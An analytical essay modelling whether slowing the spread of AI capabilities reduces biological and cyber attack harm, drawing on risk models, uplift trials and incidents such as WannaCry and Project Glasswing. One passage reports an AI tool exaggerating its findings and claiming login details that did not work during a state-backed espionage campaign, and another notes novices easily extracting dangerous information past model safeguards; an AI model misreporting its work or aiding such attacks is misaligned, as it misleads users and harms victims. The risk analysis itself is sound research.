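Suppose attacks arrive at random and emergency services can deal with two a month. The first two attacks each month do one unit of damage each, and every further attack that month does five because no teams are left to contain it.

| Average attacks a month | Expected damage a month |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 12.4 |
| 20 | 92 |
| 40 | 192 |

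Between one and four attacks a month, doubling the number of attackers triples the damage, so a restriction that halves the number of attackers prevents two thirds of the damage. When attacks far exceed the capacity to respond, the damage is again nearly proportional to the number of attacks, because almost every additional attack gets no response.

Overload also gives delay some value even when it prevents no attacks. If slower spread turns eight attacks in one month into two a month for four months, the damage falls from 32 units to 8. Imitation has the opposite effect, because it bunches attacks together.

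The Indonesian data show how uneven the load can be. Porter and White counted 250 attacks between 1994 and 2000, with none on 94 per cent of days. The four worst days had 36, 11, 10 and 6, a quarter of the total. A service that planned for the average would have been unprepared on those days. But a count of attacks does not show whether hospitals or police were overwhelmed, or how much worse the damage was if they were.

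Thirty-six attacks in one day also look like the work of an organised group. If one group can overload the emergency services by itself, keeping the capability from a thousand unconnected people does little to prevent such an overload.

The anthrax letters show that even a small attack can create a lot of work. According to the Combating Terrorism Center, 22 people fell ill or died, but at least 30,000 needed antibiotics as a precaution. Similar letters in several cities in the same week would have drawn on the same antibiotic stocks and specialist cleaners. Several pandemics released at once would be a far more extreme case.

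### Which departures favour slower spread?

The table compares each departure with the basic model, in which attacks are independent and equally severe.

| Departure | Value of slowing later spread | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation at a constant n | Higher, by a factor of 1/(1 − n) | Attacks are repeatable |
| Imitation that grows with the number of holders | Higher still | Would-be imitators lack access while the urge lasts |
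| Reaction still being built | Higher | Society survives the first attack, and access stays limited until the reaction takes effect |
| Reaction already in place | Lower | The new measures stop the people who would attack |
| Unequal severity | Higher than if every attack were terminal | Only a small share of attacks is catastrophic |
| Overload from separate attackers | Higher | The number of attacks is near the capacity to respond |
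| Overload from one organised group | Little changed | The group already has the capability |

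## Which structure fits biological attacks?

Whether biological attacks are a first-attacker risk depends on how likely the first few people able to start an epidemic are to do it. Severity alone does not make them one, even though a single release of a contagious virus could start an epidemic that kills millions of people.

### Righetti's model of lone attackers

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated how much future AI could add to the danger from lone attackers. He defines these as individuals or groups of up to five people who take no orders from a terrorist organisation or a state. An outbreak counts as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people within three years. His model multiplies six factors:

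expected deaths a year = A × L × O × R × E × D

| Factor | Meaning | Main sources |
|---|---|---|
| A | People with a given education and enough money for the equipment | American statistics on degrees and wealth, scaled up to the world |
| L | Share who could make a known virus in a working laboratory | Earlier expert estimates, and a survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters |
| O | Share of those who would also get supplies and escape detection | Success rates of past terrorist plots and other crimes |
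| R | Share who would try in a given year | Past cases, and rates of other rare violence |
| E | Chance that a release grows into an epidemic | Mainly private conversations with experts |
| D | Deaths if it does | Studies of natural epidemics |

Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. A × L × O is the number of capable actors. If only attacks that start an epidemic count as successful, R × E is these actors' attack rate λ.

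Righetti estimates the first four factors separately for three populations. Arrows in the next table show what changes if AI becomes good at coaching people in the laboratory and at planning attacks.

| | Laboratory biologists with PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| L | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| O | 67% | 26% | 26% |
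| R, per million people a year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

In Righetti's scenario, AI reaches this level if both a trial finds that it enables another 10 per cent of graduates to make an influenza virus within three months and a panel of national security judges rates AI-assisted attack plans as satisfactory. R doubles outside the PhD group because he expects more people to try something that might work. E stays at 20 per cent and D at 2.5 million deaths.

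The estimates of L are uncertain. Twelve experts in an earlier study gave highly skilled people a 55 to 75 per cent chance of success, while Righetti's survey implied about 11 per cent for PhD biologists. Success depends heavily on how long attackers keep working. Righetti assumes that of the would-be attackers who put in a month of work, about a third carry on for three months and 8 per cent for a year. According to the survey, 85 per cent of the graduates' successes would come from the few who last at least six months. AI would therefore have to speed up the work a great deal to help the majority, who give up earlier.

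These are the model's results, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets. In the last column, AI also helps discover dangerous viruses, which raises E to 30 per cent and D to 10 million.

| | Today | AI helps with laboratory work and planning | AI also helps with discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable actors | 89,000 (23,000–405,000) | 981,000 (206,000–4.87 million) | 981,000 (206,000–4.87 million) |
| Chance of an epidemic each year | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) | 1.3% (0.17–14.6%) |
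| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) | 52,000 (4,000–985,000) |

Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their pooled median for the yearly chance rose from 0.1 per cent (0.01–1) to 0.6 per cent (0.1–3.3) when AI helped with laboratory work and planning, and expected deaths rose from 2,000 (100–68,000) to 8,000 (550–250,000). The six experts alone estimated a smaller increase in deaths, from 5,000 (58–237,000) to 7,000 (500–550,000). They expected 350,000 capable actors with AI, about a third of Righetti's number. The reviewers had read his reasoning first, which may have pulled their answers towards his.

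In Righetti's scenario, AI also changes who is likely to attack. At his central values, PhD biologists account for about three quarters of the attack rate today but only about a fifth with AI. A restriction that held back everyone except trained biologists would miss most of today's risk but address most of the risk that AI adds.

### How much does each capable actor add?

Righetti's central estimate is that AI help with laboratory work and planning adds 12,000 expected deaths a year, so delaying that help by a month avoids about 1,000. Based on the reviewers' pooled figures, a month's delay avoids 500.

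Both numbers are probably too low for a government that wants to minimise average deaths, because they come from medians and the ranges stretch much further up than down. If the possible values follow a log-normal curve (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) with about the same spread as those ranges, the average is four times the median, and a month would be worth about 4,000 lives.

The table applies the terminal-attack formula to several of these estimates. The last column shows what share of slower spread's per-actor value would remain over ten years if the first epidemic ended everything.

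| Yearly chance of an epidemic | Chance within ten years | Per-actor value that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15% (Righetti's lower estimate) | 1.5% | 99% |
| 0.6% (reviewers' median) | 6% | 94% |
| 1.05% (Righetti's central estimate) | 10% | 90% |
| 3.3% (reviewers' upper estimate) | 29% | 71% |
| 12.75% (Righetti's upper estimate) | 74% | 26% |

The central estimate is very close to a per-actor structure. Reaching saturation within ten years would require a yearly chance of about 26 per cent, some 25 times higher than the central estimate. The earliest holders also do not bring the risk near its maximum, since the 89,000 people who Righetti thinks could already make a virus give a ten-year chance of 1.5 per cent. Most of the 10 per cent comes from AI adding more such people and making people more willing to attack and more likely to succeed.

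Treating the first epidemic as terminal is also pessimistic. If one epidemic killed 2.5 million people, a second would still kill millions more. If one epidemic in a hundred were terminal, slowing the spread of dangerous AI capabilities would keep 99 per cent of its per-actor value against a terminal epidemic, even at the upper estimate.

Shared uncertainty further reduces the per-actor value of slower spread. Righetti puts the chance that at least one known virus could cause a new epidemic at 40 per cent. If none could, every attacker who relied on one would fail, but if one could, all of them would have a better chance than the average suggests, and saturation would come sooner. Accounting for this leaves slower spread with 77 per cent of its per-actor value against a terminal epidemic at the central estimate, and 2 per cent at the upper one. Someone who believes the upper estimate therefore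 has a good case for the first-attacker view, provided that one epidemic would be terminal.

### How rare is the wish to start an epidemic?

Whether the upper estimate is plausible depends largely on R, the share of people who would try. The historical record suggests that R is tiny. By one count that Righetti cites, biological terrorism killed nine people between 1970 and 2019, five of them through the anthrax letters. He found no case of terrorists successfully using a contagious pathogen.

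One database lists 13 people who pursued biological agents between 1993 and 2024, about half of them with science or engineering degrees. From case histories, Righetti judges that perhaps two of these graduates would have chosen an epidemic weapon if they could have made one. That gives about 0.01 attempts per million graduates a year. Attempts to assassinate American presidents are about ten times as common, and he settles on a rate between the two, 0.03 per million a year.

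Biological attacks are rare partly because most terrorists want attention or concessions, which they can get with a bomb for much less work. A contagious disease would also kill their own supporters, and both Al-Qaeda and Islamic State directed their scientists towards weapons that do not spread. But a lone attacker may have nobody to protect. Some people probably never tried because the task looked impossible, and AI would weaken that deterrent. In Righetti's model, a little under half of the increase in attacks comes from greater willingness to attack, and the rest from greater ability.

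Aum Shinrikyo shows that a group can have the will, the money and a trained scientist and still fail. Righetti cites an estimate that the cult spent about $60 million, adjusted for inflation, on weapons of mass destruction. *Delay, Detect, Defend* (Esvelt, 2022) describes how Seiichi Endo, who had graduate training in virology, started the cult's biological programme in 1990 and reportedly tried to obtain the Ebola virus. The cult tried several times to make biological agents before it turned to nerve gas. The cult was too large to count as a lone attacker, so Righetti's figures leave out any modern equivalent.

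The public record also omits plots that police kept quiet or plotters abandoned. It includes about one American incident every three years involving ricin, a poison that does not spread between people. Some experts told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use ricin, which is at least 30 times the recorded rate. If he had underestimated epidemic attempts by the same factor, the yearly chance with AI would be about 27 per cent, enough for saturation within ten years. However, he already allows for some hidden attempts, since his rate for graduates is three times the rate in the case histories.

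Much higher rates are hard to believe. Some respondents to his survey put R for PhD biologists as high as 100 per million. About 20,000 of these biologists are already capable, so that rate would mean two releases of an engineered virus every year. Righetti suspects that some respondents misread the question.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had stopped several scientists from using its models for research that could contribute to biological weapons, according to Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026). The requests apparently came from state laboratories, according to enikos.gr's summary of *New York Times* reporting. If so, we can learn little from them about lone attackers. State scientists may have other ways to get the same help, so blocking them on one company's models might delay them only briefly.

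### Does AI help novices in the laboratory?

Righetti's AI scenario supposes that ten more graduates in every hundred could make a virus. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) provide the main laboratory evidence in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One could use the internet, and the other could also use leading AI models with filters for dangerous requests switched off. For eight weeks, the participants worked alone on tasks that stand in for the steps of building a virus.

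Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). People with AI did better at growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded compared with 55 per cent of those without it, though chance could explain that difference. They also tended to get further through the tasks they didn't finish. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

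So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a substantial effect. It had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result for the core tasks is compatible with AI multiplying the success rate by up to 2.62, which would raise it from 6.6 per cent to 17 per cent. That is a rise of more than ten percentage points, so the trial doesn't quite rule out the uplift in Righetti's scenario. However, the trial gave everyone a fully equipped laboratory and simplified some of the work, so success in real conditions would be rarer.

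The trial's figures can also serve as inputs to Righetti's model. For the core tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate a pooled factor of 1.3, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. If AI multiplied the laboratory success of everyone without a PhD by 1.3 and changed nothing else, the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15 per cent to 0.16 per cent. At a factor of 2.35, it would reach 0.20 per cent. Doubling the success of PhD biologists alone would raise it to 0.26 per cent. Help for experts could therefore matter more than modest help for novices, and experts are better at spotting an AI model's mistakes.

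Tests on computers show much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang (2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four sets of tasks that allowed a comparison. Almost 90 per cent of those with AI had little difficulty getting potentially dangerous information from the models despite their safeguards. Anthropic ran a two-day exercise in which people planned how to acquire biological weapons. Those with its Claude 4 models scored higher and made fewer serious mistakes, according to Último Segundo. A written plan does not require manual skill or months of persistence, which may explain much of the gap between these results and those of the laboratory trial.

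The models' errors may explain some of the rest. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) presented a new analysis of the conversations from the trial. It found that the 2025 models had often given wrong advice and that 2026 models were more accurate. A repeat of the trial with newer models might therefore find more uplift, though novices might still be unable to use the better answers.

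Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that lack of laboratory experience is a weak defence because the simplest forms of misuse need only basic skills. The trial offers some support, since more than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells, but about 93 per cent of that group failed to complete the core tasks. Both analyses come from SecureBio, an organisation Esvelt helped found to guard against the misuse of biotechnology, so they are not independent of his argument for delay.

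### Greenblatt's case for tolerating release

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made a higher estimate in 2025 for models that give amateurs significant help with biological weapons. He guessed that releasing such models with open weights, rather than offering them only behind strong safeguards, would cause about 100,000 additional deaths a year on average, or over 8,000 a month.

Greenblatt reasoned that COVID-19 killed around 30 million people, and that publication would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. Each tenth of a point adds 30,000 expected deaths a year, so reaching his total would take an increase of about a third of a point, or some chance of a much worse pandemic. Righetti estimated a larger increase, 0.9 points, but his typical epidemic kills only a twelfth as many people. The two therefore disagree less about the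 total than their headline figures suggest, especially if Greenblatt's average is compared with Righetti's average rather than his median.

Despite this toll, Greenblatt thought that people worried about larger risks should not campaign against publication. He put the chance that AI systems eventually take control from humans at about 30 per cent. He thought open-weight models could reduce that risk because outside researchers can study and modify them freely and the public sees what AI can do. He did not campaign for publication either, since the deaths were likely and the benefit uncertain. He expected to oppose publication once models could greatly speed up AI research, spread copies of themselves or help to develop new biological weapons.

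One reader objected that safety researchers had hardly used the largest open-weight models. They mostly worked with small ones, which would become dangerous later, so withholding the most capable models would preserve most of the research benefit. Greenblatt answered that researchers did use some fairly large models and would use more as their tools improved. The objection is still strong, because his case needs the largest models to help research in ways that smaller ones cannot. Companies could also give researchers special access, which he agreed would make publication much less valuable.

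Another reader doubted the death toll, pointing out that a contest for film-style terrorist plots held by the security expert Bruce Schneier produced many ideas for doing great damage cheaply, yet hardly anyone carries out such plots. Greenblatt agreed that would-be mass killers are scarce, but replied that a few slightly competent attempts would be enough for the low probabilities he had in mind. He also worried that early attacks might inspire others. A third reader thought 0.1 per cent was too low.

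Greenblatt's reasoning about the harms of publishing the model is per-actor. If one of the first few holders were going to cause the pandemic anyway, publishing the model would add few deaths, and he would have no great harm to weigh against the benefits.

### When thousands could start pandemics

Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a case for delay in 2022 that did not depend on AI. He estimated that 30,000 people with doctorates could build a virus from its published genetic sequence, the same number that Hendrycks and colleagues use. They lacked a virus that would credibly start a new pandemic, because nobody had identified one. A single publication identifying such a virus could immediately give thousands of people the ability to start a pandemic.

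The number would then keep growing. According to Esvelt, other laboratories typically reproduce an advance in biotechnology after one year, undergraduates after five, and school students after 12 or 13. Better AI tutors could shorten these intervals.

Esvelt's worst case is simultaneous release. With a list of suitable viruses, one skilled person could start more pandemics at once, across several airports, than nature produces in a century. Vaccines would take months at best. Society could collapse if the people who run the food, water and power supplies were unable or unwilling to work. Esvelt calls this outcome neither inevitable nor especially likely, but considers even a tiny chance of it intolerable.

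A single attacker could thus do terminal damage, which Righetti's model leaves out. But the chance that such an attacker exists still depends on how many people are capable of an attack. If the 30,000 made attempts at Righetti's rate for PhD biologists, 0.3 per million people a year, the chance of at least one attempt in ten years would be about 9 per cent. For an attempt to be close to certain, the rate would have to be about 10 per million.

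Esvelt thinks that more than a thousand "zealots" want mass death for its own sake and that nobody can deter them, but most of them lack the skills. If even ten had both the skill and a settled intention to attack soon, an attack would be almost certain, and delaying everybody else would achieve little. The disagreement is therefore about whether a handful of such people exist. The lack of past attacks is only weak evidence that they don't, because by Esvelt's account nobody had yet identified a suitable virus for them to use.

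Esvelt wants to delay the spread of dangerous capabilities until defences are ready. He proposes an international treaty banning the experiments that identify pandemic viruses, a requirement that developers insure against catastrophes, and screening of DNA orders, which could cut unauthorised access more than a hundredfold. During the delay, governments would buy reliable protective equipment for essential workers, monitor for any new agent that spreads, and install lights that kill germs in the air. These defences do not depend on knowing the virus in advance, so they could work against the first attack and against several viruses at once. They would take years to build, so a delay of a few months would cover little of the time needed, but a treaty could cover the whole period if it kept the first list of pandemic viruses from appearing.

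### Mirror bacteria

Righetti lists "mirror life" as a possible new kind of global catastrophe that falls outside his model. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand, and living things generally use only one of them. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, but the fear is that immune systems and natural predators would fail to recognise it, so it could spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

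If that fear is right, mirror bacteria come closer to a first-attacker structure than any virus discussed here. An ordinary epidemic usually ends as survivors become immune, but an organism that established itself in soil and water might never go away. Nobody could remove it, and a second release would add almost no harm. The harm also wouldn't require an attacker, because the first laboratory to make mirror bacteria might release them by accident.

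Even so, the number of holders could still matter. Suppose five laboratories had mirror bacteria and each had a 1 per cent chance a year of releasing them, by accident or on purpose. The chance of a release within ten years would be 39 per cent, compared with 10 per cent if only one laboratory had them. If each laboratory had a 26 per cent chance a year, one alone would make a release within ten years 95 per cent likely, so the other four would add little to the risk. There is no good estimate of the yearly chance of release, because mirror bacteria do not exist.

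Copying would probably be much easier than creating the first sample. The first laboratory would need to solve hard scientific problems, but a thief or colleague with a sample would only need to keep it alive. Slowing the later spread could therefore be difficult, and a plan that relied on it would have to work for as long as any sample survived. Postponing the first creation avoids both accidents and theft. It is also easier to agree on now, while no government or company has a sample to give up.

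## Which structure fits cyberattacks?

Most cybercrime has a per-actor structure. A gang that extorts one company does not stop another gang from extorting a different one, so total damage grows with the number of gangs. A self-spreading program, or a state attack that shuts down a power grid, could come closer to a first-attacker structure, because one attack can do most of the harm.

### Ransomware and fraud

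Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimated the harm from nine kinds of attack by multiplying four numbers:

harm a year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The second and third numbers together give λ, and the fourth is D, so this is the earlier formula for repeatable attacks. Their most detailed example is ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. Without AI, ten gangs each make 200 attempts a year, and 6.4 per cent succeed. Each successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million, four fifths for recovery and the rest for ransom. The total is about $102 million a year.

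Each gang therefore succeeds about once every four weeks. Even if few gangs have the capability, one will almost certainly attack soon, but denying any one gang the capability for a year still prevents $10 million of damage. This attack rate covers only active criminals. Many security professionals could carry out the same attack but never do, so withholding AI from them would prevent no attacks.

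The other scenarios range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states, and include sabotage of infrastructure. For ransomware against smaller companies, nine human experts estimated how much AI would change each number, discussed their answers and estimated again. For the other eight scenarios, the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five experts, and one human expert checked for implausible values.

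For the ransomware scenario, which both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower, so the results for the other eight scenarios may be too low.

AI could increase harm through more attacks, a higher success rate or a move to more valuable targets. With the best models of late 2025, estimated harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios, and no single factor explained the rise across all of them. The number of attacks increased most for phishing and data theft. The success rate rose in every scenario except data theft and espionage.

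The evidence on targets was mixed. AI hardly increased the number of gangs attacking large companies. It attracted more attackers to large infrastructure than to small facilities, but successful attacks on large facilities increased less than those on small ones.

In the two scenarios where harm fell, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the simulated experts predicted that AI tools would slow down or mislead skilled attackers. Murray and colleagues suspect that part of the fall came from how these experts estimated uncertainty.

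The ransomware estimates also suggest that a restriction that delayed only new gangs would prevent most of the extra attempts a more capable model would bring, even if every existing gang got round it. The simulated experts considered a future model able to solve every task in the study's two hacking benchmarks. Their most likely values were about 18 gangs making 250 attempts each, compared with ten gangs making 200 each. Total attempts would rise from 2,000 to about 4,400, and the new gangs would account for four fifths of the increase. But the number of gangs is uncertain, with a range from 5 to 64.

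### What would public access cost?

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar formula to the whole world. It starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, including spending on defence, and divides that among ten kinds of attack. For each kind, it multiplies the number of extra attempts that AI would cause by the chance of success and the harm per success. It then adjusts the total for how a developer releases the model. The table gives the results for a model as capable as Mythos.

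| Who can use the model | Extra harm a year |
|---|---|
| Anyone, with open weights | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, through the developer's service | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone, through a service with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's own staff | Less than $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues chose these adjustments themselves, so the table does not show that open weights would double the harm or that vetting works as well as they assume. They assume that vetting leaves 0.1 per cent of the risk from amateurs and 9 per cent of the risk from the most capable states. A restriction like this would mostly prevent ordinary crime. These low-skill, high-volume attacks cause 73 per cent of the $67.9 billion total.

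The extra harm comes mainly from the number of attacks. If the additional attempts by criminals succeeded only as often as today's, they would still cause about $55 billion of harm. But the calculation assumes that existing attacks succeed no more often than they do now. If existing criminals used the model to succeed as often as the newcomers, they would cause another $97 billion of harm. A restriction that didn't keep the model from existing criminals would then fail to prevent more than half of the harm.

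The estimates also leave out any benefit to defenders. If AI-assisted defence prevented half of the extra low-skill crime, the $67.9 billion would fall to $43.1 billion.

The two studies give very different estimates of the present cost of ransomware. Murray and colleagues estimate that about 3,000 people work in ransomware, thirty times as many as in their ten gangs, which implies a total cost of roughly $3 billion a year. Anterola and colleagues put the cost of ransomware against small and medium-sized companies alone at $55 billion. They admit that they chose the figures for individual crimes to add up to $500 billion, so their dollar values are weak evidence. Both studies still support the view that each additional criminal adds harm.

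In principle, experience could correct such estimates. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, point out that a predicted tenfold rise in losses should be visible in yearly damage figures. An extra $68 billion would be much harder to detect, because the 90 per cent range for the $500 billion baseline runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

### Damage from a single release

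A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another, so a single release can hit thousands of organisations. The WannaCry worm, which the American and British governments attributed to North Korea, spread around the world on 12 May 2017. Britain's National Audit Office found that the attack disrupted at least 34 per cent of NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other health services in England. The Department of Health and Social Care later estimated the cost to the NHS at £92 million.

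Two things limited the damage. Microsoft had issued a fix for the flaw two months earlier, so organisations that had installed it were much safer. A security researcher also registered a web address he found in the worm's code, which turned out to stop the worm from spreading. The National Audit Office concluded that the disruption could otherwise have been worse.

NotPetya, a worm that entered companies through Ukrainian accounting software, followed on 27 June. Western governments blamed the Russian military. *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (Greenberg, 2018) reports a White House estimate of more than $10 billion in total damage. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2023) found that disruption to the customers of the companies it hit quadrupled the loss of profits.

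The way NotPetya spread partly limited its damage. It reached organisations that used the Ukrainian software or had network links to those that did, but it did not spread freely across the internet. Luck also helped the shipping company Maersk, which rebuilt its network from a copy of essential records in Ghana. That copy survived because a power cut had taken the computer holding it offline before the worm could reach it.

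Both worms exploited the same flaw, using a tool that had leaked from America's National Security Agency (NSA). *The Washington Post* reported that the agency had used the tool for more than five years. The NSA, the first holder, did not cause a global outbreak, but two later holders did within three months of the leak. If the tool had reached fewer people, there might have been no outbreak, or only one.

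How much a second worm adds depends on how many vulnerable computers remain. Suppose each release, together with the repairs it prompts, removes a share f of the damage that the next one could do. The total damage from n releases is then

D × (1 − (1 − f)^n) / f

If f is 0.9, ten releases do only 1.1 times as much damage as one, which is close to a first-attacker structure. If f is 0.2, they do 4.5 times as much. Greenberg estimates that WannaCry, the earlier worm, did $4–8 billion in damage, less than NotPetya did, so WannaCry did not use up most of the possible harm. But NotPetya also had other ways to spread, so the comparison does not measure f for a single flaw.

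Neither worm was a terminal attack. At the rate Anterola and colleagues assume, ordinary cybercrime does $10 billion of damage in about a week. A worm could do more damage than these did, particularly if it destroyed data that nobody had backed up. But anyone who claims that the first AI-assisted worm would settle the outcome has to explain why it would be so much more destructive.

### States that already have the capability

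Compromising widely used software can give one attacker access to thousands of victims. In 2020, Russian intelligence tampered with an update to SolarWinds' network management software, and about 18,000 customers installed it. The White House later said the attackers had broken into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. They were spying, which gave them a reason to choose their victims and avoid attention. A criminal or saboteur with the same access might have harmed far more of the 18,000 customers.

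Attacks on infrastructure raise a similar question about intent. In December 2015, attackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, but the electricity companies restored it within hours by operating equipment manually. In 2024, American agencies reported that a Chinese state group had kept access to some infrastructure networks for at least five years. The agencies believed the group was preparing for possible sabotage during a conflict.

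A state in that position can already attack, so slowing the spread of AI would do little to stop it. The prospect of retaliation presumably restrains it. But delay could keep the capability from groups that care less about retaliation. The risk to infrastructure has a first-attacker structure only if one of the actors that already have the capability is likely to cause an irreversible collapse soon, and there is little sign of that in the record so far.

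The formulas for ordinary crime are poor guides to attacks on critical infrastructure and national-scale attacks. Anterola and colleagues' baseline implies six successful infrastructure attacks a year, costing $3 billion each, and slightly more than one national-scale attack a year, costing $10 billion. The public record shows far fewer. They then assume that AI adds only about $10 million a year in damage across both categories. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their experts probably cannot estimate rare, extreme damage well.

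The first reported espionage campaign run largely by AI was not catastrophic. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used the company's Claude Code tool to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The group broke into a few of its targets before Anthropic closed the group's accounts.

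The campaign shows that malicious actors can be among the early users of a new capability. That alone does not give cyberattacks a first-attacker structure, because this attack did not determine the outcome of later ones. Claude also exaggerated its findings and claimed to have obtained login details that did not work, which partly supports the simulated experts' view that AI tools can mislead skilled attackers. But Anthropic supplied nearly all the evidence, and outside researchers criticised it for not publishing the technical details needed to check its account.

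### A flaw wears out

Many attacks depend on a flaw that the software's developer does not know about. An attacker who uses the flaw risks losing it, because a victim may notice the attack and the developer may then issue a fix. The first attacker can therefore use up a flaw that later attackers would have wanted. But attackers keep their ability to find new flaws, so one with a good model can move on to the next.

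Releasing a fix also reveals that a flaw exists, and often where it is. People who could not have found the flaw themselves can then attack computers whose owners have not installed the fix. Bilge and Dumitraş (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, examined records from 11 million computers and identified 18 flaws that attackers had used before public disclosure. These early attacks lasted 312 days on average. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000.

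The early attacks were few and probably aimed at chosen victims, while the later ones came from a much larger group of attackers. Slowing the spread of AI could therefore prevent many of the later attacks, even if it had no effect on the first use.

Defenders have less time to install fixes than they used to. The security company Mandiant (2024) found in *How Low Can You Go?* that the average time between a fix and the first known attack fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five days in 2023. This average excludes flaws that attackers used before a fix existed, which were 97 of the 138 exploited flaws disclosed in 2023. It also covers only exploited flaws, so it does not show that attackers use a typical flaw within five days.

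Two studies help estimate how likely an attacker is to independently find a flaw that a defender already knows about. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) studied more than 200 exploits for flaws that their holders had kept secret. It estimated that an outsider finds and discloses 5.7 per cent of such flaws each year, and that an exploit stays usable for 6.9 years on average. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined over 4,300 flaws, mostly in browsers and phone software, and found that 15 to 20 per cent had at least two independent discoverers within a year.

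The samples may explain the difference. Many researchers search popular browsers at the same time, while the holders of secret exploits may choose flaws that others are likely to miss. Neither study includes discoveries that nobody disclosed.

In November 2026, Anthropic knew of no fix for 4,458 of the open-source flaws it had reported. If the same rediscovery rates applied to these flaws, other people would find about 250 of them within a year at 5.7 per cent, or about 900 at 20 per cent. Most of these people would probably be honest researchers, but a single attacker might be enough to exploit a flaw widely.

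The repeat discoveries that OpenSSH's developers have seen suggest that AI could raise the rate of rediscovery. VulnCheck reported that Anthropic had marked 4.4 per cent of its findings as duplicates by November, but this is a weak measure of rediscovery because a duplicate may be one flaw that the same model reported twice. Attackers are searching too. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reports that Google has confirmed that criminals or other real attackers used an AI-developed exploit for a previously unknown flaw.

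### How much time did the restrictions buy?

Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the first organisations to get access to Mythos when Anthropic restricted it on 7 April 2026. These organisations maintain widely used software, so one repair can protect millions of computers. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations.

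Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests such risks, said at the launch that the world should prepare for these capabilities to be broadly available in "6, 12, 24 months", according to The News International's *Project Glasswing explained*. OpenAI released a fairly close rival, GPT-5.5, on 23 April, only 16 days after the Mythos announcement. In AISI's simulation of a 32-step attack on a company network, GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and Mythos in six.

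With so few attempts, chance could explain that difference. By late May, GPT-5.5 was also close to Mythos on most of the exploit benchmarks Anthropic cited, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch*. On this evidence, Anthropic's lead over a publicly available model was little longer than two weeks, the average time it took to fix a serious open-source bug.

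The delay was probably longer for attackers. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with safeguards and offered fuller access only to vetted users, so criminals could not easily use all the capabilities the tests had measured. Open-weight models, whose safeguards are easier to remove, were several months behind.

Some defenders used the time well, including Mozilla, which repaired flaws in Firefox. Palo Alto Networks put five times as many fixes as usual into one release, The Decoder reports. The cloud company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws in its own systems, 400 of them serious. A flaw in wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use, would have let an attacker impersonate a bank's website, according to Help Net Security. The developers fixed it before anyone published the details.

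By October, Project Glasswing had verified at least 129,000 flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). But most of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported still had no known fix in November, and some reports were wrong. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports, saying they were not security flaws, according to VulnCheck.

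VulnCheck counted only two exploited flaws, which may mean that early fixes prevented attacks. But by November Anthropic had made public only a fifth of the flaws it had found, and attackers could exploit an undisclosed flaw for months before anyone noticed.

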